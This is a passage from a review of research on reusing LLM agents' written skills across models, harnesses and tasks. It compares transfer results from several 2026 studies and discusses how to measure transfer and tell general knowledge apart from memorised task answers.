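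The 70% figure is less favourable than it sounds, because it includes skills that the recipient never received. Before releasing a skill, the method tests it on tasks set aside from the rest. It subtracts the number of tasks the skill broke from the number it fixed, and rejects the skill if the net gain is below two tasks or 5% of the set. Ma and colleagues count a rejected skill as no change. Each agent that writes skills has five recipients per benchmark, so one rejection adds five results to the "not negative" group.

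This is a reasonable way to judge the whole method, since a sensible user would not share a skill that had failed its test, but it is less useful for judging how well skills transfer. The borrowed skill raised the score in between 42% and 70% of pairings and lowered it in 30%, or about 36 pairings.

The test before release gives recipients limited protection because it uses the author's runs. A skill that fixes many tasks for its author can break tasks that another agent already handled well. Passing the test didn't always protect the author either. In the main experiments, one skill that passed fixed 51 held-out ALFWorld tasks for its author, Llama-3.1-8B, but broke 57.

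*SKILLADAM* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with unmodified skills developed with GPT-5.5. On the held-out tasks of six benchmarks, the model scored 3.0 to 33.7 points higher than it did without a skill. The smallest gains are uncertain because each test task ran only once and the scores without skills come from an earlier paper. Both models are from OpenAI, so this is a narrower test than transferring skills between different companies' models.

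### Transfer on the skill's own learning tasks

In *SKILLREVISE*, GPT-5.5 writes a skill for one task, and an agent attempts the task with it. If the attempt fails, GPT-5.5 uses the verifier's feedback to revise the skill, and the agent tries the same task again. This repeats until the agent passes, with a maximum of three revisions.

One task required the agent to update a spreadsheet embedded in a slide. With the first version of the skill, GPT-5.5 damaged an unrelated cell. The revised version included instructions to record the cells before editing, change only the target, and compare the saved file with the record. These instructions are not specific to GPT-5.5, so another model could plausibly use them. However, they came from failures on the same task that later serves as the test.

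In the transfer experiment, four other models received GPT-5.5's finished skills for 57 tasks from *SkillsBench*. The table shows how many tasks each model passed.

| Recipient | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Own skill | Transfer lift (pp) | Own lift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 | +29.8 | +43.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 | +22.8 | +42.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 | +5.3 | +29.8 |
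| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 | +8.8 | +35.1 |

All four models improved, but by very different amounts. Opus 4.7 passed 17 more tasks and Kimi K2.6 only three more. GPT-5.5 wrote all the skills, and every model did better with the ones based on its own attempts.

The 57 tasks are all ones on which GPT-5.5 had succeeded with its skill, so the experiment leaves out skills that failed even for their author. It therefore measures how often a skill that worked for one agent also works for another. The result is useful to someone who shares skills only after seeing them succeed, but it is a poor guide to what happens if an agent shares every skill it writes.

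The full benchmark results give some idea of how much the selection matters. Opus 4.7 passed 16 of all 86 tasks without skills, and also 16 of the selected 57. If both counts come from the same runs, it passed none of the 29 excluded tasks, so a skill had nothing to break there. In the least favourable case, GPT-5.5's skills would have added no passes on those tasks either. The gain of 17 passes would then be spread over 86 tasks, giving a lift of 19.8 points instead of 29.8. The transfer would still be substantial, but a third smaller. (The main results list 53 successes for GPT-5.5, not 57, so the selection may draw on additional runs.)

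The selection also gives GPT-5.5, the skill's author, a score of 100% on these tasks, which probably includes some luck. It needed to pass each task only once in several attempts, and might fail some if it tried again with the same skill. Comparing the recipient's 58% with that 100% would therefore exaggerate the loss from transfer.

The comparison with models' own skills has a similar problem. A model developing its own skill can attempt the task up to four times, once with the first version and once after each revision, and the task counts as solved if any attempt passes. A model using a borrowed skill doesn't get these repeated attempts, because the skill is already finished. An agent that passes a task 30% of the time, whatever the skill contains, has about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of passing at least once in four independent attempts. Some of the advantage of own skills may therefore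 come from the extra attempts.

*SKILLREVISE* includes a control, but it does not answer this objection. GPT-5.5 rewrote each skill freely for three rounds, without the method's structured diagnosis. The control ended with 33 of 86 tasks solved, compared with 35 before the first rewrite and 53 for the full method. The total could not have fallen if the control had counted a pass in any round, so it does not measure the benefit of keeping the best of several attempts. Rerunning each finished skill, whether borrowed or the agent's own, would settle the question.

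*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between agents that control robots. An agent writes programs that move a robot arm and read its cameras and touch sensors. One program lowers the arm until it touches the table, because the camera's estimate of the table's height can be wrong. Afterwards the agent reviews the record of its attempts and writes a skill containing advice, reusable code and notes on what failed.

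Four agents each learned skills for the ten tasks of LIBERO-10, a set of simulated jobs such as moving cream cheese to a basket. Xie and colleagues then gave Kimi K3 one agent's skills at a time, always supplying the skill that matched the task. Kimi ran each task five times, for a total of 50 runs per condition. Each run could last up to four hours, and Kimi could reset the scene and start again within that time.

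| Author of the skill | Solved within the limit (%) | Solved without a reset (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 48 | 12 | 180.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80 | 58 | 101.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 | 42 | 86.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 66 | 54.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94 | 58 | 52.4 |

Skills from all four authors helped Kimi considerably. With Opus 5's skills, it solved almost twice as many runs in less than a third of the time. The differences between authors are less certain, because 80% and 94% are 40 and 47 runs out of 50, and each author wrote only one skill per task.

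The runs differed in their random seed, the number that fixes the random details of a simulation. In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues used four seeds per task, excluding the one on which the agent had built the skill. The transfer test used five, so it may have included that seed. Even if all five were new, Kimi faced the same ten jobs the skills were written for. The result is good evidence that agents can share a procedure for a known job, but it does not show that the skills help with other jobs. The test also did not include skills that Kimi had learned, so it is unclear whether Kimi could have done better with its own.

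### Moving a skill to another harness

Skills often refer to tools, commands and ways of running code, which belong to the harness as much as to the model. To test the effect of the harness, Zhao and colleagues kept GLM-5.2 as the model and exchanged its skills between Claude Code and Codex, using the same six benchmarks and held-out tasks as before.

All 12 transfers raised the score, by between 1.2 and 5.5 points. Skills developed in Codex added an average of 3.3 points in Claude Code, where GLM's own skills had added 7.6. Skills from Claude Code added 3.4 points in Codex, compared with 6.0 for skills developed there.

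The recipient got 43% of its own lift in Claude Code and 56% in Codex, close to the 55% and 44% from the exchange between models. In this study, then, moving a skill to another harness reduced its benefit about as much as moving it to another model. This may not hold generally, since the harness test used only one model and the other test only two, but it is a reason to record the harness when reporting a transfer.

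The experiment in *SKILLREVISE* changed both the model and the harness. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, and the four recipients ran in Claude Code. Any loss in transfer could come from the new model, the new harness, or the combination.

### How the results compare

The table lists the transfer results and the tasks each study used for scoring. Some ranges are across benchmarks and others are across recipients or authors, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

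| Study | Author and recipient | Tasks used for scoring | Transfer lift | Recipient's own lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, LiveMath | Exchange among five models | Held-out | +24.8 to +40.9 pp | +20.6 to +39.6 pp |
| Zhao and colleagues, models | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Held-out | +4.2 pp on average for each | +7.6 and +9.5 pp |
| Zhao and colleagues, harnesses | GLM-5.2 in Claude Code and in Codex | Held-out | +3.3 and +3.4 pp on average | +7.6 and +6.0 pp |
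| Ma and colleagues | Exchange among six models | Held-out | Not negative in 70% of pairings, above +5 pp in 42% | +3.3 to +10.1 pp on average, in a separate test |
| *SKILLADAM* | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4-mini | Held-out | +3.0 to +33.7 pp | Not reported |
| *SKILLREVISE* | GPT-5.5 to four models | Learning tasks that the author had solved | +5.3 to +29.8 pp | +29.8 to +43.9 pp |
| Xie and colleagues | Four models to Kimi K3 | Learning tasks, mostly or entirely with new seeds | +32 to +46 pp | Not reported |

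The held-out results are the better guide to new work, and they suggest that agents can often use knowledge gathered by another agent, including one from another company. The size of the benefit is much harder to predict. On LiveMath, every pairing gained more than 24 points, while the exchanges by Zhao and colleagues gained about four on average. The held-out tasks still come from the same benchmark as the learning tasks and may closely resemble them.

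Agents did better with their own skills than with borrowed ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons by Zhao and colleagues and in all four in *SKILLREVISE*. But across the five benchmarks used by Tang and colleagues, the borrowed skill beat the recipient's own in 23 of 54 comparisons, so an agent can gain more from a borrowed skill than from its own. An agent may be able to follow a good procedure that it would not have discovered from its own attempts.

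Ma and colleagues estimate that learning a new skill costs about $8 on average, including the practice runs, at GPT-5.4-Mini's prices. It also requires suitable practice tasks and a reliable way to mark the results, and lacking these may be a stronger reason to borrow a skill than the cost. Someone without them can install a borrowed skill, but will have no easy way to check whether it helps.

### Why the retention ratio can mislead

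*SKILLADAM* also describes transfer with a single number, the retention ratio:

retention ratio = recipient's score with the skill / author's score with the skill

A high ratio means that the recipient scores nearly as well as the author. The recipient's score includes everything it could do without the skill, so a high ratio does not show that most of the skill's benefit transferred.

Suppose the agent that wrote a skill scores 80% with it, while a recipient scores 60% with the same skill and 55% without it. The lift is only 5 points, but the retention ratio is 60 / 80 = 75%, which looks like a successful transfer. If the skill had contributed nothing, the ratio would still have been 55 / 80, or about 69%.

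The ratio can be split into these two parts:

retention ratio = (recipient's score with no skill + transfer lift) / author's score with the skill

If the recipient is already good at the tasks, the first part dominates. The GPT-5.4-mini results show how much the ratio and the lift can differ.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 with the skill (%) | GPT-5.4-mini with no skill (%) | GPT-5.4-mini with the skill (%) | Retention ratio (%) | Transfer lift (pp) |
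|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 92.3 | 71.4 | 91.2 | 98.8 | +19.8 |
| ALFWorld | 89.6 | 73.1 | 82.8 | 92.4 | +9.7 |
| SearchQA (general questions) | 87.5 | 75.9 | 78.9 | 90.2 | +3.0 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 81.1 | 36.1 | 65.0 | 80.1 | +28.9 |
| OfficeQA | 72.1 | 22.1 | 55.8 | 77.4 | +33.7 |
| LiveMath | 67.7 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 48.9 | +18.4 |

The retention ratio is 90.2% on SearchQA, but the skill added only 3.0 points there. The ratio is barely half as high on LiveMath, where the skill more than doubled the recipient's score. OfficeQA had the largest lift and the second-lowest ratio. Choosing skills by retention ratio would therefore favour tasks on which GPT-5.4-mini needed little help.

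The retention ratio can be fairly high even when a skill does harm. *SKILLADAM* applies the same test to skills from SkillOpt, an earlier method. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini scored 73.1% without a skill and 66.4% with SkillOpt's skill, a drop of 6.7 points, yet the retention ratio was 76.1%. If the model had ignored the skill and kept its normal score, the ratio would have been about 84%.

A ratio of lifts avoids this particular problem:

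share of the author's lift = transfer lift / author's own lift

On SearchQA, the skill raised GPT-5.5's score by 9.8 points, from 77.7% to 87.5%. GPT-5.4-mini gained 3.0 points, about 31% as much, and that percentage describes the modest result better than a retention ratio of 90%. But the percentage becomes unstable when the skill's author gains little. On ALFWorld, the author gained only 6.0 points and the recipient gained 9.7, or 162% as much, and a small change in either score would change that percentage considerably. Reporting the recipient's scores with and without the skill avoids both problems.

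## Why does the same skill help one agent and not another?

In *SKILLREVISE*, the same skills from GPT-5.5 helped Claude Opus 4.7 far more than Kimi K2.6. There is some evidence for each of three possible explanations. A skill may leave out steps that a strong model takes without being told, it may contain the right steps but the recipient can't follow them, or it may have been developed for a different kind of work. The wording of a skill seems to matter less, at least for strong models, although the experiments are too small to rule out moderate effects.

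### Steps that the skill leaves out

Suppose a spreadsheet skill tells the agent to recalculate all formulas after an edit. A strong model does this, then reopens the saved file and checks the cells it had to change. A weaker model recalculates, sees a report of zero errors and stops, even if it wrote the formulas in the wrong row. Both models followed the skill, but *Skill Transfer* proposes that strong models generally supply steps the skill leaves out, while weak models omit them.

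The paper turns this idea into a method for repairing skills. It compares a strong and a weak agent that have the same skill and harness but different models. The strong agent first attempts 20 learning tasks, with up to five tries at each. Tasks it never solves are dropped, because they provide no successful procedure for comparison. The repair then runs in a loop:

1. The weak agent attempts the remaining tasks with the current version of the skill.
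2. A language model turns each pair of trajectories into two lists of steps. Each step gets one of six general roles (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a more specific label, such as "check target cells". The model processes both trajectories together so that equivalent steps get the same label.
3. A diagnosing agent compares the lists. It looks for steps that the weak agent skipped, did less thoroughly or did in a different order, for extra steps that failed, and for skills it should have opened. It then groups similar gaps across tasks.
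4. An editing agent changes the skill to close the gaps. For example, it turns a missing step into a requirement and a harmful extra step into a prohibition.
5. The weak agent tries the tasks again with the edited skill. After at most six rounds of edits, the version with the highest pass rate on 30 separate validation tasks becomes the final skill.

The method also calculates a graph edit distance, which measures how much the two lists differ. It finds the cheapest way to match the steps while keeping them in order. A step with no counterpart costs 1. A matched pair costs nothing if both role and label agree, 0.5 if only the role agrees, 0.75 if only the label agrees, and 1 if neither does. Here is an invented example:

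| Strong agent | Weak agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setup: inspect workbook | Setup: read instructions | 0.5 |
| Execute: write formulas | Execute: write formulas | 0 |
| Validate: recalculate | Validate: recalculate | 0 |
| Validate: check target cells | – | 1 |
| Output: save workbook | Output: save workbook | 0 |

The total penalty is 1.5. Dividing it by the combined number of steps in the two lists gives a distance of 1.5 / (5 + 4), or about 0.17. Two lists of equal length can be at most 0.5 apart, because matching each pair of steps adds at most 1 to the penalty. The paper's example has two lists of five steps with a distance of 0.40, so those procedures have little in common.

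The distance measures how far apart the procedures are, but the edits depend on the specific gaps. In one case, an early edit got GPT-4.1-mini to recalculate its spreadsheets more often, but it still failed seven tasks after a superficial check. On one it only confirmed that the output file existed, and on another it checked the wrong row. The diagnosing agent therefore asked for a stricter rule that required GPT-4.1-mini to reopen the saved file twice, once to check the formulas and once to check the values, and not to treat a zero-error report as proof that the task was finished.

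### What the repaired skills achieved

The experiments began with published skills, including Anthropic's own spreadsheet skill. The table shows pass rates on held-out tasks.

| Benchmark | Weak agent | No skill (%) | Original skill (%) | Repaired skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, 200 tasks | GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
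| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 |
| OfficeQA, 70 tasks | GPT-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| OfficeQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 |
| DABench (data analysis), 150 tasks | GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 |
| DABench | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| DABench | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 |

The original skills raised the strong agents' scores by 1.3 to 8.5 points but lowered the weak agents' scores in six of the eight cases. The repaired skills beat the originals in every case, by 4.7 to 23.0 points. Compared with no skill, the gain was 33.0 points for GPT-4.1-mini on spreadsheets but only 1.5 to 8.7 points elsewhere, and the smallest gain amounts to one OfficeQA question. Much of the improvement over the original skills therefore came from undoing the harm they had caused.

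The repaired spreadsheet skills also helped the strong agent, GPT-5.4. Its score rose from 67.5% with the original skill to 76.5% with the version repaired for GPT-4.1-mini, and to 81.3% with the one for GPT-5.4-mini. (A single run of 200 tasks can't produce exactly 81.3%, so that figure may come from a different number of tasks or runs.)

The same skills carried over to WikiTableQuestions, where the agent answers a question about a table by writing the result in a spreadsheet cell. On 250 questions, GPT-4.1-mini improved from 44.4% with the original skill to 69.2% with the repaired one, and GPT-5.4-mini from 75.6% to 77.6%. The experiment did not include a run without a skill, so some of this gain may also come from removing harm that the original skill caused.

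These results support the missing-steps explanation but don't show that it is the whole explanation. If GPT-5.4 already took those steps on its own, writing them down should not have helped it. The paper suggests, plausibly, that it took them only some of the time. But the edits also changed existing rules. The original spreadsheet skill required the agent to always use formulas instead of entering calculated values directly. The version for GPT-5.4-mini allows fixed values when the user asks for them, a correction that could help any agent.

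In four of the six cases where the original skill lowered the weak agent's score, it also made the agent's procedure more like the strong agent's. With the original spreadsheet skill, GPT-5.4-mini's distance from the strong agent fell from 0.227 to 0.111, yet its score fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. An agent can apparently follow the same steps as a stronger one and still do them badly. According to the paper, its method is unlikely to help when the weak model lacks an ability the task requires.

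A strong agent may also be unnecessary for finding many of the gaps. EvoSkill, an earlier method, revises a skill using only the weak agent's own failures. For GPT-5.4-mini, EvoSkill came within three points of the new method on all three benchmarks. The difference was larger for GPT-4.1-mini on spreadsheets (12.0 points) and for the two small Qwen models (about 9 points each).

### Finding a procedure and following it

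An agent can write a useful skill but be unable to use it. In the OfficeQA tests by Tang and colleagues, the small model Qwen-3.5-4B developed a skill that lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5%. The same skill raised the score of the larger Qwen-3.6-27B from 42.1% to 52.9%, almost as high as the 53.7% that model reached with its own skill.

Tang and colleagues conclude from the trajectories that discovering a useful procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities. The skill described how to search long Treasury documents in several steps. The larger model followed these steps, but the small model was often distracted by the length of the documents and returned to its usual way of reading them. The evidence that the larger model benefited is stronger than the evidence that the small one was harmed, because the small model's score fell by only 1.7 points, or about three of the 172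 test questions.

An agent can follow instructions and still gain nothing from a skill. Qwen-3.5-9B's OfficeQA skill raised its own score by 4.4 points, but with the same skill Gemma-4-31B's score fell by 1.2 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 0.1. Gemini gained 12.1 points from its own skill, so it could use a skill on these tasks. Qwen's skill probably didn't contain what Gemini needed.

Tang and colleagues also found two reasons why Qwen-3.5-4B's spreadsheet skill lowered Gemini's score so sharply. The skill contained workarounds for the small model's difficulties, such as keeping Python commands to a single line. These stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts. The skill also split the checking of problems into many small steps, which could use up Gemini's limited number of actions before it finished.

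Detailed instructions for a weak model can therefore help a strong one, as in *Skill Transfer*, or get in its way. A likely reason is that the repaired skills in *Skill Transfer* were based on comparisons with a strong agent's successful work, whereas Qwen-3.5-4B's skill was based on the model's own attempts.

### Whose attempts the skill is based on

In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of a skill's source more directly. They built AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks covering six professional roles and 22 skills. They developed skills from either one model's trajectories or several models' combined, then tested the skills across models. Skills drawn from several models reached 73.1%, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for those drawn from one.

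Weaker models were often better sources than stronger ones. Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts are useful because they show what can go wrong. A strong agent that avoids a mistake may leave no sign in its trajectory that the mistake was possible. But they did not test this explanation, and weak and strong models differ in other ways. For example, a weak model may work in smaller, more explicit steps that are easier for other agents to copy.

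*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) tested the role of failures more directly. GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the skills, using sets of trajectories in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the attempts had succeeded. The best mixture depended on the work:

- Skills for ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, were best when most of the attempts had failed. The failures revealed invalid actions and dead ends.
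- Skills for fixing software bugs were best when most of the attempts had succeeded.
- Skills for spreadsheets generally benefited from more successes.

Failures can add useful information, but a skill also needs examples of what works, since sets of trajectories with no successes gave the worst results overall. This gives some support to the explanation by Belikova and colleagues, but it does not show that weaker models are better sources in general. To test that, researchers would need to compare trajectories from weak and strong models with the same share of failures.

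Counting whole attempts as successes or failures also hides any parts that an agent completed correctly before the mistake that made it fail. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a method that writes skills only from successes confirmed by a verifier, and the method brings little or no gain on tasks that the source agent never solved. The paper proposes using the correct parts of failed attempts in future work.

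Ni and colleagues found that skills distilled from a single model's trajectories also helped models of other sizes and from other families, so transfer does not require trajectories from several models.

More varied learning tasks may also help. Belikova and colleagues had five systems revise skills for PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, based on either one learning task or five. Three of the systems produced better skills for held-out work with five tasks than with one, and the other two did slightly worse. Hermes changed the most, from a loss of 1.4 points with one task to a gain of 18.0 with five. Where five tasks helped, the cause could be the larger amount of evidence as much as its variety.

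### Principles, procedures and checklists

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, tested whether it matters how abstractly a skill is written. They took the official skills for 30 *SkillsBench* tasks, listed their essential content, and used the lists to produce four new versions of each. The first gave principles and decision rules, the second gave a procedure, the third added a worked example to the procedure, and the fourth was a detailed checklist. Two models attempted every task five times under each condition.

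| Skill | GPT-5.5 (%) | DeepSeek V4-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| Original | 67.3 | 50.7 |
| Principles | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Procedure | 61.3 | 44.0 |
| Procedure with an example | 62.0 | 45.3 |
| Checklist | 58.7 | 45.3 |

Every version raised the score by at least 18 points, and the differences between versions were much smaller. The checklist scored 0.7 points higher than the principles for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +12.0) and 6.7 points lower for DeepSeek (−14.7 to +0.7). Adding an example changed the scores by 0.7 and 1.3 points. With 30 tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 8 to 16 points, so it can't rule out smaller effects.

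Keeping the content constant is also difficult. GPT-5.5 scored 5.3 to 9.3 points lower with the new versions than with the original skills. Chance could explain those differences, but the rewriting may have removed useful emphasis or reminders. The versions may also differ in length, which would make the effect of abstraction harder to isolate.

In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen3 models the same principles written at three levels of detail and tested them on ALFWorld. The wording made more difference to the smaller models. The 4B model did best with the middle version, and the 14B and 32B models did best with the most detailed one. The 8B model scored 32.1% without a skill and less with every version. Model size alone was therefore a poor guide to how much detail an agent needed.

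Trajectories of the 8B model suggest why. Without a skill, it often solved tasks in a few direct actions, but the skills made it explore and deliberate more than it needed to. When Yu and colleagues rewrote the skills for this model, using its failures as feedback, its score rose to 57.9%. The rewrite changed the skills' content as well as their wording, but the gain shows that the model could benefit from a skill that suited it.

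The difference between the two studies may come from how much the skills could help. On the *SkillsBench* tasks, every version brought a large gain, so changes in wording mattered little by comparison. On ALFWorld, the middle version changed the Qwen models' scores by only 3 to 7 points in either direction. When the benefit is that small, slightly distracting text can turn it into a loss.

### Long documents and short guidance

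Long skills gained little in *SkillsBench*, but the long and short skills there were for different tasks. *From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes* (Wang, Ren and Zhang, 2026) compared long and short guidance on the same 45 scientific programming problems. The long version was a full skill package of about 2,500 tokens. The short version, called a gene, was about 230 tokens of keywords, a brief summary, a few steps and warnings about mistakes. The scores are the average share of checks that the programs passed.

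| Guidance | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| Full skill | 50.7 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Short guidance | 59.9 | 48.2 | 54.0 |

The full skill raised the weaker model's score by 7.2 points and lowered the stronger model's by 9.4, an average loss of 1.1 points. The short guidance helped the weaker model almost as much and left the stronger model's score nearly unchanged, an average gain of 3.0 points.

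Wang and colleagues also tested parts of the full skill separately. The workflow section raised the average score by 1.5 points, while the overview lowered it by 4.7. When cut to about 230 tokens each, the workflow and the list of pitfalls gave gains of 0.5 and 1.0 points respectively, less than the 3.0 points from the short guidance. In another test, guidance containing only warnings based on past failures gave the largest gain, 4.6 points. This fits the idea that failures contain useful information if someone condenses it first.

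These results call for caution for several reasons. The prompts told the model to follow the full skill's instructions carefully but to treat the short guidance as general direction. This alone could have made the full skill more restrictive. Small differences in score are also uncertain, since the average score without guidance was 51.0% in one test and 49.8% in another. The models wrote each program in a single response, so the results may not apply to agents that can open files and correct their work. One of the three authors works at EvoMap, the company that developed the short format.

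AFTER also provides evidence against the rule that shorter skills are better. In one experiment, 13 models attempted the tasks in a single response with either a handcrafted skill or one written by a language model. The handcrafted skills focused on particular scenarios, while the generated ones covered their subjects more broadly. For example, the handcrafted SQL skill explained how to turn an unfamiliar database into structured data, while the generated one covered queries, performance and several ways to connect to a database. Averaged over the 13 models, the handcrafted skills raised the share of fully solved tasks by about 0.1 points and the generated ones by 2.7. Extra material can be useful when the tasks vary, even if much of it is irrelevant to any one task.

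### The same skill in a different job

A skill can also fail because the recipient is doing different work. Belikova and colleagues developed one version of a PDF skill on project management tasks and another on data science tasks. Each version raised scores in its own role, by 11.7 points for project management and 6.2 for data science. When they swapped the versions, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

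The roles use PDFs for different purposes. A project manager may need a summary for executives, while a data scientist needs to extract data for analysis. Advice about choosing the main points is useful for the summary but could lead an agent to leave out data that the analysis requires. These figures suggest a skill's description should state the purpose of the work as well as the file type, because an agent that reads only "for working with PDFs" can't tell that the skill was developed for a different job. They cover only the PDF skill, so other skills may transfer better between roles.

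## What separates domain knowledge from memorised tasks in a skill?

Domain knowledge in a skill helps with tasks that weren't used to write it, whereas a memorised detail helps only with the task it came from and can be useless or harmful elsewhere. Both raise scores on the learning tasks, and both can still work when a second agent uses the skill, because any agent that can read an answer can copy it. Scores can therefore distinguish the two only if the experimenter changes the tasks as well as the agent.

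### Four kinds of content

Suppose an agent practises on 40 invoices from one company and then writes a skill for checking invoices. The file could contain any of these invented lines:

| Kind of content | Line in the skill | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| General procedure | "Before reporting a difference, look for a later credit note that cancels it." | Most invoice checks |
| True fact about the domain or its tools | "The accounting system exports refunds as positive amounts marked CR." | Any task that uses this system's exports |
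| Task-bound rule | "Always compare column F with column J." | Workbooks that happen to have this layout |
| Answer leak | "Invoice 20817 was overcharged by £412.60." | One invoice |

The column rule came from a single practice workbook, so an agent that follows it in a workbook with a different layout will compare the wrong figures. The leaked answer is correct but concerns one invoice, so an agent with different invoices can ignore it. A task-bound rule can therefore do more harm on new work than a leaked answer.

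Piao and colleagues give an example from biomedical programming tasks. An edit changed one skill's instruction from creating a summary file when the task required one to creating one for every task. This raised the score on the learning tasks by 5 points and lowered it on new tasks by 5. An earlier edit in the same run had added general checks on the required files and the number of rows and columns. It raised the learning score by only 2.5 points but the score on new tasks by 10. With about 40 test tasks, 5 points is only two tasks, so the example illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it precisely.

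A line can also be wrong without being memorised. One of the self-written skills in *SkillsBench* gave the wrong units for a 3D scan, while Li and colleagues note that the expert skill for the same task includes a warning against assuming millimetres. Both lines are about how to read scan files, which applies beyond that one task, but the first is false.

### Concrete details can be knowledge

A filename or an odd format in a skill can be domain knowledge rather than a memorised detail. Suppose a skill says "Name each report supplier_date.csv". Even a very capable model could not work out this convention, because it is arbitrary. The rule is useful knowledge if the company names all its reports this way, but task-bound if only one practice task did. The wording is the same in both cases, so the difference depends on whether future tasks use the convention.

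AFTER, the benchmark of workplace tasks by Belikova and colleagues, relies on conventions of this sort. A task may require the agent to extract transactions from a bank statement without specifying the software library, the output format or how to handle multiple pages. The skill is supposed to supply those details, so removing everything concrete from it would remove much of what the benchmark is meant to test.

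In *SkillsBench*, Li and colleagues require a skill to contain expertise for a class of problems and never the solution to one instance, which would make it a "hidden answer key". A skill may explain how to approach the class, but it may not contain a task's expected output, the exact commands that solve it, or task-specific filenames, paths or constants.

This principle is sound, but applying it takes judgement. Li and colleagues studied the ten tasks on which skills helped most and found that successful skills often contained details that the verifier checks and an agent could not infer. For one task, which involves reading the structure of a 3D model, the skill gave the exact file format the verifier expects, and the pass rate rose from 0% to 59.3%. The format is domain knowledge if other programs that use such files also need it; otherwise, the skill only taught the agent how to pass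 one test.

The pass rate can't show which of these is true, because the benchmark tests each skill only on the task it came with. Reviewers check that each skill would be useful for similar tasks, but the experiment doesn't include those tasks. The claim that a skill covers a whole class of tasks therefore rests on how its author wrote it and on the reviewers' judgement.

### An answer key works for any reader

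A skill can help an agent that had no part in writing it without containing real knowledge, because the file may simply record answers to the learning tasks. If it gives the overcharge on invoice 20817, every agent that opens the file and has to check that invoice will get it right, including agents that never saw the learning tasks.

An answer key may even transfer better than a procedure, because copying an answer takes very little ability. Weaker agents often fail to carry out every step of a procedure. If a skill greatly improves every recipient's performance on the tasks it was learned from, the cause could therefore be excellent instructions or leaked answers.

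This limits what the experiments on learning tasks can show, because both the robot experiment and *SKILLREVISE* tested transfer on the tasks the skills were written for. In *SKILLREVISE*, Kimi K2.6 gained much less than Claude Opus 4.7 from the same skills, which suggests that most of the skills didn't simply contain the answers. If they had, Kimi should have gained more. This is weaker evidence against task-bound rules, which an agent still has to carry out.

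Poor transfer does not prove memorisation either. The recipient may lack a tool, fail to open the skill or be unable to follow it.

### A two-by-two design

A better experiment varies the agent and the tasks separately. It tests the skill with the agent that wrote it and with a new agent, each on the learning tasks and on held-out tasks. Each of the four combinations needs its own run without the skill, because the agents differ in ability and the held-out tasks may be harder or easier than the learning tasks.

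This invented example has 40 learning tasks and 40 held-out tasks. Without a skill, the author passes 16 tasks in each set (40%) and the recipient passes 12 (30%).

One skill is an answer key to 12 learning tasks that its author had failed. With it, the author passes 28 of 40, a lift of 30 points. The recipient could already solve two of those 12 tasks, so it gains ten and passes 22, a lift of 25 points. The skill contains no answers to the held-out tasks for either agent to copy.

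The other skill contains a real procedure. It produces the same scores on the learning tasks, but it also helps the author pass 26 held-out tasks and the recipient pass 20.

| Tasks | Answer key: author | Answer key: recipient | Procedure: author | Procedure: recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | +30 pp | +25 pp | +30 pp | +25 pp |
| Held-out | 0 pp | 0 pp | +25 pp | +20 pp |

The two skills have the same top row but differ in the bottom row, so an experimenter who tested only the learning tasks could not tell them apart, however many recipients took part.

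If the held-out lift is high for the author and near zero for the recipient, the skill probably contains something general that the recipient can't use. If the held-out lift is negative for both, the skill may contain task-bound rules that mislead any agent that follows them. Most skills mix several kinds of content, so a smaller lift on held-out tasks doesn't mean the whole skill was memorised.

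### A partly completed example

*Work2Skill* (2026) fills three of the four cells. A person carries out a computer task, such as booking a flight, while a program records the screen, mouse and keyboard. A language model then writes a skill from the recording. Because the recording shows a complete solution, including the particular destination and date that the person entered, the model could easily copy the answer into the skill. It is instructed to replace such details with general descriptions and to keep the rules, the order of steps and the final checks.

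The experiment used 64 office and everyday tasks. Each task also had a variant in the same application with different names, values or constraints. The flight task's variant, for example, had a new destination, date and seat preference. The table gives the lift from skills written by GPT-5.5, in points on a 100-point score that includes partial credit.

| Tasks | GPT-5.5, the author | Qwen3.5-9B, a new recipient |
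|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | +10.5 | +12.4 |
| Changed variants | +8.3 | Not tested |

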